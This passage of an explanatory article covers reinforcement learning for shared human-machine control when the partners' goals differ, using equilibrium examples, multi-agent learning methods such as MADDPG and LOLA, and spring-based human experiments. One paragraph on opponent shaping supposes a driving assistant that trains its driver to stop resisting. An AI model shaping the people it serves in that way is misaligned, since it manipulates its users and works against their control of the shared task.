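# Reinforcement learning for human-machine control when the partners have different goals

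## Two controllers, one system, two sets of goals

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same physical system at the same time. A driver and a lane-keeping assistant turn one steering wheel, a patient and a motorised exoskeleton move one leg, and a worker and a robot arm carry one load. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace the term to work on space robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 in their survey, 20 used reinforcement learning, methods by which a machine improves its behaviour through trial and error, and the number rose sharply in 2024. The partners in shared control often have only roughly the same goal, although they are usually described as working towards a common one.

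Steering is the most familiar case. A lane-keeping assistant finds the lane markings with cameras and applies a turning force, or torque, to the wheel. The driver can feel this as a tug or nudge, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) studied the tug in a driving simulator in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*. An existing assistant looked 0.7 seconds ahead and steered towards the centre of the lane, but the sixteen drivers, when steering unaided, moved on average about ten centimetres towards the outside of a bend before entering it. With the assistant on, driver and motor pushed against each other for part of each bend. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the two torques had opposite signs.

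The next assistant tested followed a path fitted to the drivers' own average and supplied some torque in anticipation of the curve. Conflicts became 2.3 times less frequent, and the torque that drivers applied fell by a factor of 3.2. These figures do not isolate the effect of the path, because the new assistant also differed from the old one in structure. Part of the drop in driver torque came from the motor doing more of the turning. Drivers did not rate the new assistant as significantly more useful or satisfying.

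A driver who disagrees with a driving assistant can switch it off. In a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, lane-keep assist was the second most commonly disabled safety feature, at 42 per cent, and half of those who turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Some of these complaints probably come from bad sensing, such as failing to allow for a cyclist or a parked car, rather than from different goals.

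### State, input, policy, cost

Control engineers describe such a system by its *state*, the list of numbers that fixes its condition at a given moment. For a car following a lane, the state might hold the sideways position, the heading, the sideways speed and the rate of turn. Each partner contributes an *input*, such as a torque or a steering angle. The *dynamics* are the rule that takes the present state and both inputs to the next state:

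$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_{h,k}, u_{m,k})$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, and $u_h$ and $u_m$ are the human's and the machine's inputs. On a steering wheel, the two inputs add. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching racing technique, the learner's torque and the machine's torque together set the steering angle. The learner feels the machine's torque through the wheel and adjusts to it. Neuroscientists use the same kind of equation to model two people moving one cursor, as in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*.

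A *policy*, or control law in control engineering, is a rule that maps the observed situation to an action. Each partner judges policies by a *cost function*, the quantity it tries to minimize. A *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) models each partner's cost as error plus effort, based on neuroscience studies in which people moving against a resisting environment adapt as though they were reducing that sum.

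Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that the reward it collects over time goes up. Köpf, Nitsch and colleagues (2019), in *Partner Approximating Learners (PAL)*, write the quantity that partner $i$ maximises as

$$R_i = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_i^k \, r_i(x_k, u_{i,k}, u_{p,k})$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at one time step, $u_p$ is the other partner's input, and $\gamma_i$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The other partner's input matters twice over. It can enter the reward directly, and it always enters through the dynamics, because it helps to decide the next state.

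Definitions of shared control vary widely. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier definitions and proposes one in which a person and a robot act together, at the same time, in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warning lights, full automation and *traded* control, in which person and machine take turns. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares systems in production cars from four makers. The Ford and Nissan systems in the study kept centring the car while the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, which is shared control. The General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring when the driver steered, which is closer to traded control.

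### Between common and opposed interests

Two partners' costs can range from identical to directly opposed. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) gives the human and robot a single cooperative cost, so the only difficulty is predicting how the human will pursue it. In a zero-sum game, such as arm wrestling, one partner's gain is exactly the other's loss.

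Most shared control falls between these ends. Game theorists call this a *general-sum* or *mixed-motive* game, and Köpf and colleagues call it a mixed cooperative-competitive problem. In their example, a person carries a piece of equipment from one place to another with a robot's help. Both partners' rewards favour getting it there, but a tall person would like to carry it higher than a short person would, and the robot may have its own preferred height. For driving, *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) writes the two objectives separately, each with its own reference path, and notes that they may be the same or different.

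The labels for these interactions are not settled. Jarrassé and colleagues classify two partners moving one object to different targets as competition, the same category as two children grabbing for the same cookie. That label seems too strong when the targets are close together. The partners also share the goal of saving effort.

### What each partner can observe

The machine typically has good information about everything except the person. In the setting of Köpf and colleagues it has:

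- a model of the system's dynamics, from engineering design or learned from data;
- a measurement of the current state;
- its own reward function, because somebody wrote it;
- the partner's past inputs, which it senses or deduces one time step after the partner has applied them.

The machine does not know its partner's reward function or policy, and the two have no channel for sharing this information. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues also allow for the person's policy to change during the task, for instance as the person's assumptions about the robot change.

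The person is in a similar position, but with less precision. Drivers have a rough sense of the line they would like to take, not a formula for it. They see the road and feel through their hands how the wheel resists or helps. Abbink and colleagues make it a design principle that each partner should perceive directly how the other is altering its action, without waiting for the car to respond. But from the force on their hands, drivers can feel only which way the motor is pushing now, not the path it is following or the weights in its cost function. Laboratory games can give people even less information. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) showed people their own current cost as the height of a bar on a screen and hid the machine's actions.

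### Two targets for one position

A small example shows what follows when goals differ slightly. Let the position of some object be the sum of two pushes, $S = u_1 + u_2$. Partner 1 would like the object at 1 and partner 2 would like it at 0.6. Each pays for its distance from its own target and, at a lower rate, for its own effort:

$$J_i = (S - g_i)^2 + 0.1\,u_i^2, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_2 = 0.6$$

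A *best response* is the action that minimises one's own cost given what the partner does. For partner 1, holding $u_2$ fixed, the cost is a parabola in $u_1$, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$2(S - 1) + 0.2\,u_1 = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad u_1 = 10\,(1 - S)$$

In the same way $u_2 = 10\,(0.6 - S)$.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions, each a best response to the other. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) explains that in steering, this means neither the driver nor the assistant can improve its performance by changing only its own torque. Here both equations must hold at once. Adding them gives $S = 16 - 20S$, so $S = 16/21$, or 0.762. Substituting this back gives $u_1 = 2.381$ and $u_2 = -1.619$, with costs of 0.624 and 0.288.

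The partners move the object by about three quarters of a unit, but one pushes forward by well over two units while the other pulls back by more than one and a half. Subtracting one best response from the other gives $u_1 - u_2 = 10\,(g_1 - g_2)$, so the gap of 0.4 between the targets becomes a gap of 4 between the pushes. If both targets were 0.8, the object would end up in exactly the same place, but each partner would push by only 0.381 and have a cost of 0.016.

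The best the two partners could do together is to minimise the sum $J_1 + J_2$, which gives equal pushes of 0.390, a position of 0.780 and costs of 0.063 and 0.048. The object is almost where it was at the Nash equilibrium, but partner 1's cost is about a tenth of its Nash value and partner 2's is about a sixth. Both costs could not fall together in a zero-sum game, so this game is not purely competitive.

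Each partner has a reason to move away from that point. If partner 2 keeps pushing by 0.390, partner 1 can cut its own cost from 0.063 to 0.034 by pushing harder, and partner 2 can similarly gain by easing off. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, defines a social dilemma as a situation in which cooperation is better for everybody but each participant can gain at the others' expense. The two-target problem is a mechanical example. These incentives alone don't establish whether partners who learn by trial and error end up at the Nash point.

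In a Nash equilibrium, the partners act simultaneously. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one partner, the leader, chooses first, anticipating the other's best response, and the follower then makes that response. If partner 1 leads, it substitutes partner 2's best response, $u_2 = (0.6 - u_1)/1.1$, into its own cost function before minimising it.

| Outcome | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Position $S$ | Cost to partner 1 | Cost to partner 2 |
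|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.381 | −1.619 | 0.762 | 0.624 | 0.288 |
| Partner 1 leads | 0.382 | 0.198 | 0.580 | 0.191 | 0.004 |
| Partner 2 leads | 1.145 | −0.260 | 0.885 | 0.144 | 0.088 |
| Joint optimum | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.780 | 0.063 | 0.048 |

A leader that accounts for the follower's counter-push pushes less, because the follower would cancel most of a hard push. Both partners then do better than at the Nash equilibrium, though each would do better still if the other led. The modeller chooses whether the person leads or follows. Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, model the driver as an imperfectly rational follower.

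The waste is large because the effort weight is small. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the Nash pushes are 0.467 and 0.067, and neither partner pulls backwards. According to *OpenLKA* (2025), which collects data from lane-keeping systems in production cars, many manufacturers cap the steering torque so that a sudden correction does not startle the driver. In the example, capping the machine's push also lowers both partners' costs. If partner 2 is the machine and cannot push harder than 0.5 in either direction, the equilibrium costs fall to 0.205 and 0.095, about a third of the original figures.

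In the example, partner 1 can respond to a push it has already observed without knowing partner 2's target. To work out the equilibrium in advance, it needs partner 2's target and effort weight. Watching partner 2 is not quite enough to determine these values, because a pull of 1.619 at position 0.762 is a best response for a partner with target 0.6 and effort weight 0.1, and also for one with target 0.438 and effort weight 0.2.

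The same pattern appears when the system is a moving car instead of a single number. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears ahead. The collision-avoidance controller steers for a path to the left, and the modelled driver steers for a mirror-image path to the right. Each has a cost function that adds squared path error and squared steering angle over the next two seconds. When the two weight path error equally and ignore each other, they steer in opposite directions and the car goes down the middle. When each compensates for the other's steering, both steering angles grow until they reach the Nash equilibrium. When the driver is the leader, the car runs closer to the follower's path, just as the object in the table ends up almost on partner 2's target when partner 1 leads.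 When both minimise the combined path errors, neither steers.

These drivers are simulated, and real ones may not behave this way, although *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* offers some evidence that people coupled to a robot do act in a game-like manner. The cooperative result is to steer straight ahead, which wastes no effort and is a fair compromise between the two paths, but leads into the obstacle. Both cost functions penalize distance from a preferred path and steering effort, but neither penalizes collisions.

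## Why reinforcement learning struggles when the partner also has goals

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. The same action in the same situation has the same result on average, so the learner can improve its estimates through repeated trials, and a single number measures its progress. When a partner is also learning, the results of the learner's actions change over time, and when the partner wants something slightly different, a single number can't measure progress for both. The pair also faces problems that a lone learner doesn't, such as having several possible stable outcomes or never reaching one.

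### The environment keeps changing

*Non-stationarity* is the change in a learner's environment that comes from the partner's changing behaviour. The two-target example shows it in its simplest form. Suppose that partner 2 starts by doing nothing, so $u_2 = 0$, and that the partners then take turns playing their best responses:

$$u_1 = \frac{1 - u_2}{1.1}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{0.6 - u_1}{1.1}$$

| Who has just responded | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Position $S$ | Cost to partner 1 | Cost to partner 2 |
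|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Partner 2 | 0.909 | −0.281 | 0.628 | 0.221 | 0.009 |
| Partner 1 | 1.165 | −0.281 | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.088 |
| Partner 2 | 1.165 | −0.513 | 0.651 | 0.257 | 0.029 |
| Partner 1 | 1.376 | −0.513 | 0.862 | 0.208 | 0.095 |
| Limit (Nash equilibrium) | 2.381 | −1.619 | 0.762 | 0.624 | 0.288 |

Partner 1 first learns that a push of 0.909 has a cost of 0.091. One response later, the same push has a cost of 0.221, although the object and partner 1's cost function have not changed. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain why this is so damaging for common algorithms. Many of these algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from it repeatedly. Once the partner's policy changes, the stored records no longer describe the current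 environment.

The escalation does have a limit. After each response, the responder's distance from its Nash push is 1/1.1 times the partner's distance from its own. Because this factor is below 1, the process is a *contraction* and the pushes converge, but slowly. Halving the distance takes about seven responses, and cutting it to 1 per cent takes 49. The factor equals $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the effort weight, so a weight of 1 would make it one half. With a weight of 0, each partner would add 0.4 to its push in every round without limit.

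### No single measure of progress

Every response in the table lowers the responder's own cost, but both partners end up with higher costs than at the start, when partner 2 was idle. Their combined cost rises from 0.187 to 0.912. A lone learner that kept improving its policy could not end up with a higher cost than it started with.

When the partner also has goals, the designer of a learning machine has no obvious way to test whether it has improved or decide when it should stop learning. The machine's own cost can fall because it has found a better way to do the task or because it has shifted effort onto the person. Its cost can also rise while its policy is improving, if the person is improving faster. The designer could add the two costs together, but neither partner is minimising the sum, and the machine doesn't know the person's cost.

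### Several places to settle

The two-target example has only one Nash equilibrium. In *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) study a system almost as simple, in which the state is one number and each partner corrects it by a fixed multiple of its current value. With $N$ partners, this system can have up to $2^N - 1$ equilibria, so a pair can have three.

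A case of their model shows why this matters. Two partners balance an unstable object whose deviation from upright doubles at every step if nobody acts. Each has a cost of half the squared deviation plus the square of its own correction, so their cost functions are identical. Starting from a deviation of 1, the three equilibria are:

- both partners correct by 0.74 times the deviation, at a cost of 1.43 each;
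- partner 1 corrects by the full deviation and partner 2 by half of it, at costs of 2 and 1;
- the same with the roles exchanged.

Each partner wants the other to do the heavy work. If both settle for the light share, their combined corrections only cancel the doubling, and the object never returns to upright. If the partners instead take turns choosing their best response to each other, they stay at the equal split only if they start exactly there. Otherwise they move away from it and end at one of the unequal splits. For example, if partner 2 is idle at first, partner 1 does the heavier share permanently.

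Even a machine that knew both cost functions exactly couldn't tell from them which equilibrium the person was heading for. For systems with more than one state variable, it is hard to guarantee that an algorithm will find an equilibrium at all. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) describes the convergence of such computations as an open question in general.

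### Learning that goes round in circles

Most learners adjust in small steps instead of jumping to a best response. In *gradient play*, each partner repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost at that moment. This works in the two-target example, which is a *strictly monotone* game. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) explains that such games have one equilibrium and that gradient play reaches it.

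The object's position settles long before the pushes do, though. If both partners start with zero push and change it at each step by 0.1 times the slope of their cost, the object is at 0.759 after ten steps, almost exactly its final position, but the pushes are only 0.745 and 0.013. Over the next few hundred steps the object hardly moves while the pushes grow towards 2.381 and −1.619. An engineer who watched only the position would think that learning had finished when most of the conflict had yet to develop.

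A small change of costs stops gradient play from converging at all. Let partner 1's cost be $u_1 u_2$ and partner 2's be $-u_1 u_2$. Partner 1 wants the two inputs to have opposite signs, partner 2 wants them to have the same sign, and the only equilibrium is at zero. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_1 - 0.1\,u_2, \qquad u_2 \leftarrow u_2 + 0.1\,u_1$$

From $(1, 0)$ the pair moves to $(1, 0.1)$, then $(0.99, 0.2)$, and so on around the equilibrium. One lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37 per cent further out than it began. With smaller steps the path is closer to a circle, but it still spirals outwards. Adding an effort term of $0.05\,u_i^2$ to each partner's cost makes the path spiral inwards, although it still spirals outwards if the step size is 0.2.

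Shared control is not always safe, even when both partners dislike effort and learn slowly. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows this for systems with linear dynamics in which each partner tries to keep squared deviation and squared effort low. Gradient descent finds the best policy for a lone learner on such a system. But when two partners have partly aligned goals, some Nash equilibria are *saddle points*, and gradient descent moves almost every nearby pair of policies away from them.

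To see how common such equilibria are, the researchers drew 1,000 random systems for each of many settings of the costs and inputs. Depending on the setting, between none and a quarter of the systems had one. In two of these systems, learners that started close to the equilibrium left it and settled into a permanent cycle, which the researchers say can happen however small the steps are. The systems were random matrices, not models of cars or limbs, so the results don't show how often this would happen in shared control, but they do rule out a general guarantee that learners will converge.

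*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for similar systems. Each learner, unaware of its partner, estimates how the state responds to its own input, computes the best policy for that estimate, follows it for a while, and then repeats the process over a longer period. The estimated model is wrong because it leaves the partner out. But the partner's steady behaviour affects the estimates, so each learner in effect plays a noisy best response to the partner's last policy. The researchers prove that this process reaches the Nash equilibrium if best responses contract towards it, as they do in the two-target example. In their simulations without this contraction, the learners could oscillate indefinitely.

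There are also limits that better learning rules probably can't remove entirely. *Agentic Markets* (2025) cites a 2003 result by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that in some games, no learning rule leads to the Nash equilibrium if each learner adjusts without using the other's payoffs. A person and a machine that can't tell what each other's goals are face this problem. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) write in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that there is no known rule that is practical to compute at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. These are worst-case results, mostly about games with a finite number of actions, and a particular steering or lifting task may be much easier.

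### How little data a person can supply

Even a learning process that converges may need far more interaction than a person can give. Lowe and colleagues trained simulated partners for 25,000 episodes on one of their simpler tasks. With a person, 25,000 ten-second trials would take about 69 hours without a break.

The theory of Chu and colleagues also suggests that learning takes a lot of data. In the best case, their learners' error shrinks with the fourth root of time, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Weak contraction makes this much worse. In the two-target example, halving the distance to equilibrium takes about seven responses. If each response needed twice as much data as the one before, the total data needed would grow about 150-fold.

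Köpf and colleagues note that a machine can speed up most of its learning with a simulator, but can gather new information about its partner only at the pace of real interaction. This information also goes out of date. After an hour with a machine, a person has usually learned something or become tired, so data from the first ten minutes no longer match their behavior.

### Learning as if alone

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have developed several responses to these problems, mostly for software agents. The simplest is the *independent learner*, which treats the partner as part of the environment. It needs no information about the partner, so it is easy to use with a person. Chu and colleagues showed that it can work when the equilibrium is stable and the learners keep their policies fixed for long enough.

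Standard deep reinforcement learning has a poor record on this problem. Lowe and colleagues tested five kinds of independent learner, including an independent version of their own method, on a task where a speaker names a landmark and a listener has to move to it. The best reached the right landmark in 32 per cent of trials. Both partners had the same goal, so conflicting goals did not cause the failures. The speaker could name the right landmark and still get a penalty because the listener went the wrong way. Köpf and colleagues used independent learners as a baseline in a pendulum experiment because the weaknesses of such learners are well known.

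### Training the partners together

Lowe and colleagues' remedy, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), reached 84 per cent on the same task. It is an *actor-critic* method: the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. An ordinary critic takes the learner's own observation and action as input. In MADDPG, the critic for partner $i$ estimates

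$$Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

where $x$ contains information about the whole state and $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the actions of all the partners. If all the actions are known, the next state depends only on the physics, which stays the same however much the policies change. Each partner has its own critic, so their rewards can differ. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each actor works from its own observations. This is *centralised training with decentralised execution*.

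The method has been influential. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, but its centralised critic is. The method solves only part of the problem. The critic's estimate of future reward still depends on what the partner will do next, so it goes out of date when the partner's policy changes. The critic also does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

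A machine could record a person's steering torque and feed it to such a critic, but a person can't meet the other requirements of centralised training. To update the critic, the algorithm needs the action that the partner's current policy would take in the next state of each stored record. It may need millions of these actions, and a person can't supply them instantly as software can. The algorithm also restarts the simulation thousands of times, whereas a person remembers the last trial and brings new habits and expectations to the next one. Finally, the training program adjusts both partners, but an engineer can change only the machine.

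Lowe and colleagues offer a way around the first obstacle by letting each learner estimate its partners' policies from their observed actions. In the speaker-listener task, this worked as well as using the real policies, even though the estimates were inaccurate. But the partners were software, which could generate as much data as the algorithm needed.

### Anticipating the partner's next lesson

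Centralised training accounts for what the partner does. A learner can also account for how the partner will *change*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this idea as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the total rewards the partners expect. An ordinary learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$. A LOLA learner assumes that the partner is about to take an ordinary learning step of size $\eta$, and raises the reward it expects *after* that step:

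$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

Here $\delta$ is partner 1's step size. The first term after $\theta_1$ is the ordinary learning step. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ shows which changes in partner 2 would help partner 1, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how partner 1 can alter the direction in which partner 2 learns.

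In the two-target example, where each policy is a single push, the second term is $-4\delta\eta\,(1 - S)$. While the object is short of partner 1's target, this term reduces partner 1's push, because a harder push would teach partner 2 to pull back harder. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an ordinary learner as partner 2, the costs settle at 0.512 and 0.206, compared with 0.624 and 0.288 at the Nash equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.455$, the assumed learning step takes partner 2 to its best response, and the result is exactly the outcome in which partner 1 leads.

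Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each lose 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 points per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81 per cent of runs they learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move).

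These results depended on a lot of information about the partner, because the update rule uses the partner's policy parameters, reward function and learning step. In a harder coin-collecting game, the cooperative choice is to take coins of one's own colour. These made up about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA learners took when they had access to each other's parameters, but about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. A person has no list of parameters to share and cannot report the gradient that LOLA needs, which is how a small change in the machine's policy would alter the direction of the person's learning.

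LOLA's assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner can fail even between machines. *COLA* (2022) points out that it is false whenever both partners use LOLA. In the two-target example, two LOLA learners with $\eta = 0.455$ each hold back to allow for the other's predicted response, and the object stops at 0.516, short of both targets. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) modified the LOLA rule to make learning settle more reliably.

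More recent methods have removed other requirements. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) avoids LOLA's noisy second derivatives. Advantage Alignment, described in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), can handle continuous actions and incomplete observations, as shared control requires. But its formula still includes an estimate of how well each action serves the partner, which depends on the partner's rewards.

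Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with varied partners could replace an explicit model of how the partner learns. Their learners played half of their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which was which. They learned to identify and adapt to a partner within a single game of 100 rounds, and came to cooperate with each other. Learners that met only other learners, or were told which kind of partner they had, came to defect. This is probably the most useful idea in this line of research for a machine that has to work with many different people, because the varied partners can be simulated. But the simulated partners would have to resemble people, and each fixed strategy in this experiment consisted of just five probabilities of cooperating.

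*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method whose inputs most closely match what a machine can observe in shared control. A neural network learns the update rule through simulated play. In use, the rule needs only the learner's own payoffs and both players' moves. The method had the best average score across five games, but in the most complex one, the coin game, it learned nothing beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. One version needed 256,000 simulated lifetimes of practice, so the method still needs a lot of data, although that data comes from a simulator.

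When the new method played 50 matches of prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, by the end the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the new method in only 16.4 per cent. When the researchers froze the method's policy after the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the changing policy had taught the ordinary learner to give way. Two copies of the method cooperated with each other almost all the time. People may not learn as ordinary learners do, but a driving assistant with this ability and a badly chosen cost function could train its driver to stop resisting.

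### Sharing the reward

A more direct approach is to make the machine's reward depend partly on the partner's result. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) does this with *social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology. The measure is an angle that represents a learner's target division of rewards, where 0° is selfish, 45° is equal and 90° is altruistic. Each learner loses reward in proportion to the difference between its target angle and the angle of the actual division.

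In one game, groups of five gather apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Selfish populations had an average collective return of −9.9, and populations that wanted equality did little better, at 1.1. Altruistic populations reached 564, and mixed populations with an average angle of 75° reached 1,939. In a second game, however, uniformly altruistic populations did better than any mixed ones. Altruism also concentrated most of the reward in a small part of the population. Some learners in uniform populations may stop pursuing their own task and work only for the shared reward, a version of the *lazy agent problem*.

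When one partner is a person, a designer can change only the machine's preferences. Suppose that partner 2 is a machine that minimises the sum of both costs, while partner 1 is a person who minimises only their own. The equilibrium costs fall to 0.286 for the person and 0.117 for the machine, less than half of their Nash values. The two still work against each other, with pushes of 1.613 and −0.774. If the machine minimises only the person's cost, it moves the object to 1 and the person does nothing. That suits someone carrying a heavy load, but not a patient who needs the exercise.

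Reward sharing also requires the machine to have the person's reward function, which it lacks in shared control. If the machine minimises the sum of the two costs but uses 0.8 as the person's target when the true target is 1, the person's cost is 0.561. This is only a tenth below the Nash value, so an error of 0.2 in the target cancels most of the benefit.

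## How people act when physically coupled to someone with other goals

To predict how a person and a machine will end up behaving together, a designer has to assume something about how the person acts, usually that people settle on a best response to their partner. Experiments on pairs of people can test this assumption. The experimenters set each person's cost function, so they can calculate the Nash equilibrium in advance and see whether the pair reaches it.

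### A prisoner's dilemma made of springs

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a task about physical effort. Two people sat side by side with a divider between them, each holding the handle of a robot arm. On each trial, each player pushed a cursor forward to touch any point along a bar 15 centimetres wide. A simulated spring resisted each push, and its stiffness depended on how far sideways both players had moved.

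One end of the bar stood for cooperating and the other for defecting. The stiffnesses came from the prison sentences in the usual story: 3 units each if both cooperate, 7 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 0 for that player and 10 for the other. Let $x$ run from 0 at the cooperating end to 1 at the defecting end. Interpolating between the four corners gives player 1 a stiffness of

$$K_1 = 3 - 3x_1 + 7x_2$$

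Moving to the defecting end reduces the stiffness of a player's own spring by 3 units, wherever the partner is, and increases the partner's by 7. Defecting is therefore always the best response, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, even though both springs would be less than half as stiff if both cooperated.

The players knew none of this. The researchers asked them only to do the task as easily as possible. Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials. The researchers reassigned the ends of the bars at random before each set, so the players had to find the easy side again. Eight other people played alone, with a handle in each hand.

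Everybody began at chance, with about a quarter of trials in each of the four combinations. In all eight pairs, mutual defection became more common over the 40 trials, and mutual cooperation fell below chance. All eight people who played with both hands came to prefer cooperation, and mutual defection almost disappeared.

The formula suggests a simple reason for the difference. Someone holding both handles feels both springs, whose stiffnesses add up to $6 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$, so any move towards defecting makes the task harder. Pairs and individuals could have learned in the same way, by moving towards whatever felt easier, and ended up in opposite corners because they felt different stiffnesses.

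The experiment also has a weakness. Defecting is best whatever the partner does, so players can find the equilibrium without predicting their partner, or even knowing that they have a partner. Braun and colleagues note that the Nash action in this game also limits the worst force a player can face. In the two-target example, by contrast, the best push depends on the partner's push.

Their second game required more coordination. Two players moved a virtual mass whose position was the sum of their hand movements. One player had to bring it to the right height and the other to the right sideways position, and each saw only their own coordinate. Springs pulled both hands back. If both players pull along the diagonal, each hand travels 71 per cent as far as it would if each player pulled only in their own direction, and the energy stored in each spring halves. But pulling in the partner's direction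 takes effort and helps only the partner, so the Nash equilibrium is for each to pull only in their own direction.

On average, pairs pulled close to their own directions, and people using both hands pulled close to the diagonal. This result was much less uniform than the first. Some pairs and individuals ended up far from the predicted directions, perhaps because they had not finished learning a harder task.

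### Learning, habit and the last few centimetres

An equilibrium is an end point and doesn't describe how people reach it. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) compared learning models using the 2009 prisoner's dilemma data and new data from sixteen people. The new participants played two spring versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two positions to match and the other wants them to differ.

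The researchers tested two kinds of reinforcement learning. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and chooses the better ones more often, while *policy gradient* learning adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. They ran each with and without an *intrinsic cost*, a penalty for moving away from one's previous position. With the penalty, the reward on trial $t$ is

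$$R_t = 1 - F_t - 0.5\,|a_t - a_{t-1}|$$

where $a$ is the position along the bar, from 0 to 1, and $F$ is the force, scaled so that the stiffest spring gives 1. A jump from one end of the bar to the other costs as much as half the maximum force.

When the researchers reduced each movement to a binary choice, such as "cooperate" or "defect", all the models fitted about equally well, but they differed in how well they matched people's exact positions. Policy gradient learners clustered at the ends of the bar, and Q-learners without the penalty spread out too evenly. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's positions clustered near the Nash corner and thinned out gradually away from it. Q-learning with the penalty came closest to this pattern, and it also fitted the matching pennies data best. The penalty might represent the effort of moving differently, the effort of planning a new movement, or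 habit. Other, untested learning rules could fit as well.

The exact positions also qualify the 2009 result. Over 40 trials, the average position rose from 0.5 to about 0.7. That counts as defecting if the only options are "cooperate" and "defect", but it is less than halfway to the equilibrium at 1.

In the symmetric version of matching pennies, players' positions correlated strongly with their own positions on the previous trial and hardly at all with their partner's. A machine would probably predict such players better by starting from their last action than from the best response to the machine's last action.

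### People as noisy optimisers

People who stop short of an equilibrium may still be learning, or may be unable to optimise more precisely. *Bounded rationality* is the idea that people try to do well but have limited information, time and capacity for working out what is best. In games, one way to express it is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one:

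$$p_i(a) \propto p_{i,0}(a)\, e^{-\beta_i \bar{J}_i(a)}$$

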